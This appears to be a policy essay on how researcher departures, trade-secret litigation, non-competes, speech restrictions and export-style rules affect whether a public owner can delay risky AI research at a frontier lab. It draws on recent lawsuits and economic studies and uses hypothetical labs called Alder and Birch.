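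Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Brittain's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*. Even if Li and Fraiture had taken everything xAI said they had, xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them or that they used the material once they worked there. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the former employees, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

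A company can sometimes be liable for what its employees do in their jobs, but Li had never worked for OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden observed, this was partly because xAI had obtained a restraining order that kept him from working there. The order protected xAI's code, but it also cost xAI the chance to argue that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly stole.

xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Its new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood well, and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

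On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. She held that asking a recruit about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. She wrote that a different ruling could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

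One trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, but if they follow it, new labs will legally be able to learn a lot from the people they interview. Birch could ask Alder's researchers what they had worked on and which projects had gone well. A candidate who answered in too much detail might break the law, but Birch probably would not unless it asked for secrets or knowingly used them.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

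If xAI's case had gone further, the company would have had to show that its code had ended up in OpenAI's systems. In older cases, companies could often point to evidence visible from outside. Autodesk, which makes design software, was able to continue a case in 2015 because a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as its own.

In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won a temporary court order by pointing to how quickly a competitor, AllRide, had advanced. WeRide's former chief executive had founded AllRide, and WeRide also accused its former head of hardware of copying source code. Ten weeks after the hardware head's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that an expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the unusual place on the roof that WeRide's code was designed for.

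Beck Reed Riden expected such arguments to be harder to make about AI models. Labs release new capabilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is not very suspicious. Even a model's developers often cannot say which part of its training produced a particular ability, and an outsider would first need access to the developer's code and training records.

Birch's speed would be ambiguous evidence against it. If Birch were running automated experiments after ten weeks, Alder could argue that only stolen code explained the speed. But Birch might have been quick because its founders remembered which approaches had failed, or because AI agents had written most of the new code. As those agents improve, experts will find it harder to say that nobody could have built such a system in ten weeks without stolen code.

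### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI has gone further than xAI's did, although it concerns consumer hardware rather than AI model training. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its device subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees* (2026), Apple alleges that a former employee kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files.

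In August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before the trial. It also alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations and say that Apple monitored Liu's personal messages without authorisation after he left.

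No court has decided who is right. In October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Apple's spokesperson said in November that the court had ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Such an order would protect Apple until the trial but would not be a finding that OpenAI had stolen anything.

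OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining secrets about OpenAI's planned devices by rehiring a worker who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies the counterclaims. In October, OpenAI had said that an employee who returned to Apple sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said then that it had looked for OpenAI's information and found none.

OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to use personal Apple devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard to separate work and personal material when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027.

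The figure of 400 moves comes from OpenAI. Apple has accused at least 13 people, about 3 percent of that number, so most of the moves have not led to a specific complaint. Apple may find it easier than a frontier lab would to prove that a rival used its secrets, because an engineer can take a device apart and compare it with a stolen drawing. There is no equally simple way to find a stolen training method inside a model.

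### Criminal cases

Stealing trade secrets is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison per count. The main AI case is against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

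A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge, but let the theft convictions stand (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

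Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, and the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

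Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*), but the theft convictions stood. A prosecutor who can show that someone deliberately took secret files does not have to trace them into a competitor's finished model. Having to trace them is what makes a civil case against the next employer so difficult.

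In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device that OpenAI staff had found plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegation, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

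The OpenAI engineer was a current employee, so the case does not involve a departure. An executive who sat through the same meetings could resign the next day and remember much of what people had said. Remembering it would not be a crime, and OpenAI would have to show that the executive later disclosed or used a particular secret, or was about to.

### Who decides whether to sue

If Alder's researchers did take secrets to Birch, Alder's managers would normally decide whether to sue. They might have good business reasons not to. A lawsuit can discourage future recruits and, as Apple found, provoke a countersuit. The old employer may even want the new company to succeed. Alphabet invested in Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, so if it ever suspected the founders of using Google's secrets, suing them could hurt its own investment.

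Companies may also sue when the public is in no danger. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* called trade-secret litigation a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about Apple. A small spinout might drop a harmless project because it could not afford a legal defense, while a well-funded one continued a dangerous project.

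Prosecutors usually depend on the company to notice the theft and help prove it, even though they are supposed to act for the public. Google detected Ding's copying, reported it and testified at the trial. If a lab preferred to avoid publicity, prosecutors might never hear of a similar case.

A lawsuit may also end without stopping the work. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017 over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken before he joined Uber. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Waymo had settled with Uber in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million and a promise that Uber would not use its confidential information. Uber went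 on developing self-driving cars. Alder could settle with Birch on similar terms, taking shares and leaving Birch free to continue the research that the public fund had wanted to delay.

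## Do limits on changing jobs slow the spread of knowledge, and at what cost?

Limits on changing jobs seem to slow the spread of knowledge, but they also push some people, often the most productive, towards places without the limits. Most of the evidence is about inventors in older industries such as computer chips, disk drives and cars, because economists can use patents to track them between employers.

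### Knowledge that moves with people

A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, which gives a partial record of where its ideas came from. If an engineer moves from one chip company to another and the new employer's patents start to cite the old employer's, the engineer probably brought some knowledge along. In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that chip patents cited local work more often in regions where engineers moved a lot between local companies, especially in California. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes a similar result from a later study of European drug companies, in which inventors showed only a weak tendency to cite nearby work once the analysis left out people who had changed employers.

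Some recruits teach an employer much more than others. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them if the new employer was less tied to its existing technology, if their expertise was far from the employer's, and if they worked outside its core business. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* suggests this may be because employees are reluctant to change methods that fit together closely when a newcomer knows another way.

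On this evidence, Birch should learn readily from its founders because it has no established methods. A large lab that hires a rival's pretraining specialist to do more pretraining may learn less from the hire.

Knowledge can also flow back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that chip companies became more likely to cite another company's patents after losing employees to it. Alder's remaining staff might therefore hear from friends at Birch how the delayed experiments turned out.

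### What spinouts inherit

In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) followed the makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997, including 40 spinouts. They scored each company on its technology and on how often it was among the first to sell a new size of drive. Parent companies with higher scores tended to have spinouts with higher scores. The difference in technology scores between two parents' spinouts was about 15 percent as large as the difference between the parents themselves, after adjusting for the spinouts' age, sales and year of entry. For being early to market, the figure was 11 percent. Spinouts were also more likely to survive than other new entrants.

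Companies were most likely to produce spinouts when they had strong technology or skill at opening new markets, but not both. Agarwal and colleagues think that employees grow frustrated when a company shelves their work and see a business opportunity in what was shelved. They cite Conner Peripherals, whose founders came from Seagate and Miniscribe. Those companies had developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in much the same way.

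In the study's estimates, being quick to market reduced the chance of a spinout only at companies whose technology was more than two standard deviations above average, and the result is only marginally significant. If the pattern is real, delaying research for safety could make spinouts more likely, because the delay deliberately leaves a lab's knowledge unused. Two disk-drive makers, Quantum and Control Data, prevented spinouts by creating subsidiaries to pursue the new markets, but an owner that wants the work to stop cannot use this approach because the subsidiary would continue the work.

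### Gains from hiring AI workers

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) is the study closest to AI. Wang, Feng and Sun searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI skills and found roughly 1.2 million AI workers. They then scored each of 3,502 listed companies by the average share of staff who worked on AI at the employers its AI recruits came from. A company that drew half its AI recruits from employers where 2 percent of staff worked on AI, and half from employers where 1 percent did, scored 1.5 percent.

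Doubling that score was associated with about a third of a percent more sales from the same materials, capital and staff. This is small, but AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. Wang and colleagues estimate that the gain, relative to the number of AI workers, was two to three times what earlier studies had found for ordinary IT workers.

They also concluded that the gains came mainly from hiring people out of "flat" companies, meaning those with few layers of management. This is doubtful because they measured flatness by dividing a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed 12. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, so it counts as flatter than a start-up with 30 employees and three levels, which scores 10. The gains may instead show that recruits from large companies are more useful.

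Well-run companies might both sell more and attract recruits from AI-intensive employers. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used differences between states' non-compete laws, which affect who can move but should not directly affect the new employer's sales. They still found gains, but trusted only the direction of those estimates, not their size. A listed company's sales are also weak evidence about a frontier lab's next model, since the study counts a bank hiring a data scientist the same way as Google hiring a pretraining expert.

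### Silicon Valley and Route 128

If knowledge moves with people, restricting job moves should slow its spread. The classic argument for this compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the cluster of technology companies around Boston that Silicon Valley overtook. Stanford Law School recounts that AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist, noticed that people in Silicon Valley moved between companies while people along Route 128 stayed where they were, and that she saw the difference as largely cultural.

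Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, proposed that the law led engineers to change jobs more freely in California than in Massachusetts. Because California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce non-competes, an engineer there could take know-how straight to a competitor. Companies lost some secrets this way but gained others from the people they hired. California had not planned this effect, since its ban on non-competes dates from 1872.

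*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) tested the idea with a monthly government survey. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. So did men in California's other computer clusters, which have the same law as Silicon Valley but not necessarily the same culture.

Outside computing, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the ban covers them too. Fallick and colleagues had expected this because they theorized that job-hopping is useful mainly where innovation is fast and uncertain. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, took it as a sign that the law was not the main cause. Comparing states at one moment cannot settle whether it was, because California differs from the others in many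 other ways. A better test would use a state that changed its law while everything else stayed roughly the same.

### Michigan's accident

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905. On 27 March 1985 it passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban along with other older statutes. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes, and a Michigan employment lawyer recalled that the change came "out of the blue". Two years later the legislature adopted the usual test of reasonableness for non-competes, retroactive to 1985. Because the repeal was not a response to how often people changed jobs, economists could treat it almost like an experiment.

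In a 2008 draft of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, published the following year, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming identified 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had patented in Michigan or in ten states that restricted non-competes throughout. They recorded a job move when two successive patents by the same person belonged to different companies. They compared the change in job moves in Michigan with the change in the other states, so that a national recession, for example, would affect both groups.

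Mobility in Michigan rose, but less than elsewhere. In the draft, inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers than the comparison predicted. Carlino gives the published estimate as 8 percent. For inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average, mobility was a further 12.4 percent lower, probably because most of a specialist's possible employers compete with the current one.

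The effect may also have weakened with time. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan lawyer, rated the ease of enforcing a non-compete at 1 out of 10 before the change, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 once judges "got sick of noncompetes". He said employers also became less keen on non-competes because, besides helping them retain staff, the clauses kept them from hiring other companies' staff.

### The inventors who left the state

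In a 2015 study, Marx, Singh and Fleming examined whether Michigan's inventors avoided non-competes by moving to states that still did not enforce them. The figures below are the percentages of patents that showed such a move.

| Inventors living in | Before the 1985 change | After it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| States without enforceable non-competes throughout | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

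Michigan's rate was twice the roughly 0.16 percent it would have fallen to if the state had followed the others. Inventors also became less likely to leave for states that did enforce non-competes, which is hard to explain if they were leaving because of Michigan's economy in general. The result held when Marx and colleagues left out moves to California, and it disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had changed in Ohio instead, or a year earlier or later.

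Among inventors whose patents were cited by other inventors more than the median, the rate of leaving rose to nearly three times the rate predicted from the comparison states, compared with about one and a half times for the rest. The gap was even wider between inventors with many collaborators and those with few.

These percentages are tiny. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the main comparison uses only about 50 moves, perhaps ten of them out of Michigan after the change. Matching inventors more loosely added many more patents and gave similar results, so the direction of the effect seems fairly secure, though the exact doubling does not.

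*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals who stayed in Michigan became more likely to switch industries and that those who switched earned less, presumably because their old skills were worth less in the new field.

### New companies, investment and patents

Findings from the wider economy are mixed. In a 2024 paper, Jessica Jeffers combined LinkedIn employment histories with changes in several states' non-compete laws. She found that stricter enforcement led fewer people to leave their jobs and fewer new companies to form, but established companies that relied on skilled staff invested more in equipment. Employers seem more willing to buy equipment when they expect to keep the staff who will use it.

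In a 2023 working paper, Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei compared patenting across US states as they changed their laws on noncompete agreements between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized increase in the enforceability of these agreements led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the following decade.

Carlino found almost the reverse in Michigan. Using census data from 1977 to 2013, he compared the state with its neighbours, with the ten states that restricted non-competes, and with a weighted average of states chosen to resemble Michigan. Michigan's rate of new business openings did not fall relative to any of these groups. Job creation by new businesses rose by 6 to 8 percent in some comparisons, though the gain was not statistically significant in the comparison with the weighted average. Michigan's inventors received more patents overall, especially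 for mechanical inventions, but fewer for drugs.

Carlino's result comes from one state over nearly three decades, so it could reflect other events there, such as changes in the car industry's fortunes. Johnson and his colleagues used changes in many states, so their estimate is a better guide to the average effect. But results differed between machines and drugs, so the average may not apply to a particular field.

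Other findings also favour limits. Carlino cites research by Conti, who found that companies in states that enforce these limits more strictly were more likely to attempt risky, potentially path-breaking research. That could be good in most industries, but an owner worried about dangerous projects might not welcome it. If Alder's managers knew that nobody could take the automated experiments to a competitor, they would have more reason to fund them.

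### How a local limit can increase leakage

Non-competes could reduce the number of moves and still make leakage worse. Suppose that in a normal year 100 researchers change employers within a country that supervises its labs, and ten leave for labs abroad. This is roughly the ratio of moves within Michigan to moves to states without enforceable non-competes in the two patent studies. If the country then starts enforcing non-competes and the Michigan estimates apply, the numbers change as follows.

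| Moves per year | No non-competes | With the 8 percent estimate | With the 19.8 percent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the country | 100 | 92 | 80 |
| To labs abroad | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 112 | 100 |

The limit hardly changes how many people move, but it doubles the number who leave the country's supervision. It also stops moves between supervised labs, which makes a spinout or a foreign lab more attractive by comparison. A public owner of all the supervised labs has less reason to fear moves between them.

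Limits on changing jobs would probably drive fewer people out of a country than out of a state, because moving from Michigan to Minnesota requires no visa. But AI researchers already move internationally for work, and the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make someone leave. Marx and colleagues spoke to an engineer in New York who had accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. His old employer threatened to sue but never did, and the competitor moved the job to California. He told them the non-compete was "the only reason I'm working in California today".

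Limits on changing jobs that slow rivals may also slow work that makes AI safer. A non-compete applies equally to someone who carries a training recipe and someone who knows how to stop a model from concealing what it can do. When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in early 2026, it gained safety expertise that an enforceable 12-month non-compete would have delayed. Nobody has measured how much safety research depends on such moves, but if it depends on them as much as patenting seems to, the loss could be considerable.

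### Staff who cannot leave, and staff who cannot speak

People who can resign and find similar work have some power over their employer. Under a one-year non-compete, Jan Leike could not have gone straight from OpenAI to Anthropic. He would have had to choose between staying quiet and spending a year away from frontier research. His managers would have known this and could have worried less about his objections.

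The same loss of power would help an owner whose staff oppose a safety rule. But an employer cannot write a non-compete that binds only the staff who want less caution. A non-compete would have weakened OpenAI's staff when they threatened to join Microsoft in 2023, and it would have equally weakened the researchers who pressed the company to support regulation in 2026.

Restrictions on speech do more direct harm. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

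Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and said he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, and outsiders cannot know which warnings they missed while the agreements were in force.

Banning former employees from criticizing OpenAI did nothing to protect its technology. Someone who kept the promise could still have taken every training method they remembered to a competitor, and telling the public that safety tests were too hurried would have given competitors very little. Such promises harm a public owner rather than help it, because departing staff may be the only people who can say that managers are ignoring its rules.

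Confidentiality terms are harder to judge because labs have real secrets to protect, but they can have the same effect as non-competes. Pletcher, Schiller and Rosenblatt (2023), in *What California Can Teach Us About a World Without Non-Competes*, describe a contract that treated as confidential all information "usable in" or related to the employer's industry. In 2020 a California appeal court found that the contract would bar the employee from securities work for life, and refused to enforce it. A lab that defined every test result as confidential could similarly make it hard for a former safety researcher to work for an outside evaluator, or to explain why a model seemed dangerous.

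In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking AI companies to permit criticism related to risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 now protects some AI whistleblowers, but employees unsure whether it covers a particular warning may still say nothing.

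### Would shorter, paid limits avoid these costs?

Defenders of restrictions can fairly answer that most of this evidence concerns badly designed ones. American non-competes usually last one or two years. In a 2009 survey of engineers cited by Marx and colleagues, about 70 percent of those asked to sign a non-compete were asked only after they had accepted the job, when it was too late to bargain over it.

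A lab could instead pay a departing researcher's full salary for three months and bar them during that time only from the kind of work that a safety rule had delayed. Having to pay would give the lab a reason to use the restriction sparingly. The researcher could still go to a university, an evaluator or an unrelated project at a competitor, and could criticise the lab in public as long as they did not reveal its technical secrets.

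A three-month wait would avoid much of the harm. A researcher who can return to work that soon can still credibly threaten to resign, and has less reason to leave the country than someone facing an unpaid year. The wait would also remove some of the value of a training recipe. In the earlier example of a method three times as efficient as the next employer's, the advantage would fall to about 2.3 times.

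None of the economic studies tested a restriction like this, though, and two of their findings give some reason for doubt. Michigan's law affected specialists most, and a frontier researcher may be so specialised that a ban on one kind of work covers nearly everything they would be hired to do. People also tend to avoid jobs that might break a non-compete even when nobody threatens to sue. In interviews with workers who had left their industries, Marx found only one who had left because of a legal threat. A researcher unsure whether a new project was too close to the old one might avoid it too.

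Paying people on garden leave does not by itself protect their speech, either. They are still employees who owe their employer loyalty, so they may be unable to warn anyone safely during three months of paid leave.

### How frontier labs differ from Michigan's employers

An inventor in Michigan had many possible employers, even in a specialised field, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A clause that forbids joining a competitor can therefore shut a researcher out of frontier work altogether. Averages are also less useful in a small field. An 8 percent fall in mobility does little for an owner if the one person who understands the delayed experiments still leaves.

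The disk-drive evidence is harder to apply to AI because of the computing power involved. A disk-drive spinout needed a factory or a supplier, but an AI spinout training a frontier model may need billions of dollars for chips. The shortage of chips already restrains such a company, so a non-compete for its founders might add little. A non-compete would add more restraint where the dangerous work needs far fewer chips, as Alder's might.

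The largest difference is speed. Patent studies can date a job move only to somewhere between two patents, often years apart, and Johnson and his colleagues measured lost patents over a decade. Such measures cannot show whether a competitor caught up in four months or ten, which matters when the delay lasts twelve months. Labs also keep many of their training methods secret instead of patenting them, so few patent citations would record the knowledge an owner would most want to contain.

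## What could a public owner do about departures?

A public owner that wants Alder's delay to hold could try to keep the researchers, slow their moves, restrict how they use what they know, offer them other work, or extend the delay to the companies they start. It could do some of this through its votes at Alder. The rest would need a law, because a shareholder has no authority over people who have left or companies it owns no part of.

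### Keeping researchers at the lab

The Sanders bill's levy would make it harder to keep staff, because it would halve their stakes. If staff owned 10 of Alder's 100 shares before the levy, they would own 10 of 200 afterwards, or 5 percent. To bring them back to 10 percent, Alder would have to give them another 12.5 shares and give the fund 12.5 to match. The fund would still own half, so the staff's gain would come entirely from founders and outside investors, whose combined stake would fall from 45 to 40 percent. Those shareholders might accept a smaller grant, limited to the 200 researchers on the delayed project, with shares that vest only when the delay ends.

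The US government has cut pay at companies it controlled and still kept most of their executives. In 2009 the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set top executives' pay at seven companies it had rescued, including AIG and General Motors. He cut their cash pay by about 90 percent on average, and the Treasury reported the following March that about 85 percent of the executives were still at their companies. But some people had left before he ruled, and few banks or carmakers were hiring during the financial crisis, whereas frontier AI researchers in 2026 have much better offers.

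*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, argues that many core researchers are already so rich that they care more about a lab's mission, their standing and interesting problems. The terms of the delay could therefore matter more to them than a bonus. The fund objected to AI models running experiments at Alder with little human review, so it could let the team continue if a person approved each experiment. It could also publish the tests that the project must pass to resume. Some of the eight who founded Birch might have stayed on those terms, though the fund would have to be sure that the slower version was safe.

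### Would researchers stay at a state-controlled lab?

jhallard's essay describes an invented scenario in which a government could take control of a lab and lose what made it valuable. The government forces Anthropic to make a model stop refusing certain military work. Staff stop working late, and within a month three or four key people leave, probably starting with senior safety researchers. Investors then lower their valuation of the company, which makes it harder to pay for computing power and keep the remaining staff. The government ends up with board seats at a lab that has fallen behind, while the leading research continues elsewhere.

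The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that a nationalised Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The article gives this as one reason for expecting Beijing to steer labs through procurement, standards and access to computers instead of seizing them. Both arguments are plausible, but there is no data on departures to test them because no government has yet taken over a frontier lab.

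Who leaves probably depends heavily on what the state wants. In jhallard's scenario, the first people to leave object to removing safeguards. A fund that added safeguards would probably keep those people and lose a different group.

Automation could also weaken the threat to leave, as jhallard acknowledges. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. On this view, an owner could wait for automation to advance. But with rented AI agents, each of the few people who still matter could do more damage by leaving.

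### Paid leave for a few roles

If researchers leave anyway, the owner could use a short paid wait like the three-month one described earlier. It would have moved Birch's start from the fourth month of Alder's delay to the seventh, so the delay would have lost five months instead of eight. It would also be cheap. If 20 of the project's 200 researchers left in a year and each earned $1 million a year, paying them all for three months would cost $5 million.

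Alder could not use a contract to impose a compulsory wait after resignation in California, where a court would probably treat it as a void non-compete. Congress could override state law for a few roles, as it has done for senior bank examiners. Since the mid-2000s, federal law has made those who leave a banking regulator wait one year before working for a bank they recently examined. The rule covers a small group and leaves them free to work for any other bank.

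A waiting period for AI researchers could likewise cover only people who had worked on a delayed project and were moving to a developer outside the rule. It would slow every such move, whatever the reason. Besides the burden on specialists, the main objection is that an owner could repeatedly extend a short wait. The law would also have to end the person's duty of loyalty on the day they resigned, so that they could warn the public while still being paid.

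### Why the labs cannot agree not to hire from one another

A fund that owned half of every large lab might prefer the simpler option of having the labs promise not to recruit each other's researchers. From about 2005 to 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had secret agreements of this kind among themselves. In 2007 Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

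The Justice Department sued in 2010, and the companies settled by accepting court orders that barred such agreements for five years. Employees then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 technical staff, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected the other four companies' offer of $324.5 million as too low, and in 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million, or roughly $6,500 per employee before legal fees.

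Common ownership would probably not protect the labs from a similar case. American competition law treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business, which cannot conspire with itself. But Alder and another half-public lab would each have private shareholders who profit at the other's expense, so a court would probably treat them as competitors. The Sanders bill's ban on coordinating rivals would be another obstacle.

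Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2004 for the programme that matches new American doctors with hospitals, after doctors had sued over its effect on their pay. For AI labs, though, an exemption would do little good even if the courts respected it. The exempted agreement would block moves between labs the fund already supervises and leave Birch, which had signed nothing, free to recruit from all of them.

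### Restricting what people may do with their knowledge

American nuclear law restricts what people may disclose even after they change jobs. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it and stays secret unless the government declassifies it. A physicist who left a weapons laboratory in 1990 still may not share Restricted Data they learned there with an unauthorised employer. Anyone who passes it on to harm the United States or help another country can be sentenced to life in prison.

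A comparable AI law could restrict methods for automating AI research. Alder's eight researchers could then work wherever they liked, but could not use those methods at Birch without a permit. The law would apply whether they had left for more money or because of the delay.

Nuclear secrecy has been easier to enforce because the American government ran nearly all the early research and controlled the uranium. AI researchers work at many private companies and universities, and often publish or independently rediscover each other's methods. Independent discovery is hard to restrict even under nuclear law. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided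 whether the law can restrict ideas that people work out for themselves.

Restricting what staff can disclose could seriously hinder their warnings. An Alder employee who thought managers were secretly continuing the project might be unable to explain that suspicion without describing a restricted method. Congress would need to let staff report such details to an independent body authorized to hear them, and even then the public would learn less than it would without the restrictions.

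### Restricting the work itself

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to support the development or production of chips at Chinese plants making advanced processors or memory. The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and everyone in the United States, whether or not they knew any secrets. It took effect within a week.

Employers reacted immediately. The American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

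Some Americans stayed in China's chip industry, despite a claim online that all of them had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, an American citizen who had founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, continued to lead it, and its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national. The Commerce Department later exempted individuals working for companies from the United States and many allied countries, which suggests that the original rule had covered more people than necessary.

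A rule like this for AI could keep Alder's American researchers from resuming the delayed work in London or Toronto, where a public stake in American companies would not reach them. It would be much less effective with foreign researchers, who could leave the country and no longer count as US persons. According to jhallard, a meaningful share of frontier-lab staff are on visas or have dual citizenship. The rule would also forbid Americans to do work that was legal where they lived, which is a serious restriction even if they could still speak freely about their former employer.

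### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict its AI researchers' travel. The restrictions started at DeepSeek in early 2026, and by May other private companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that researchers the authorities considered strategically important, including some at Alibaba, needed official approval to travel abroad. In September the approval requirement was extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, noted that the family requirement was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. All these accounts rely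 on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

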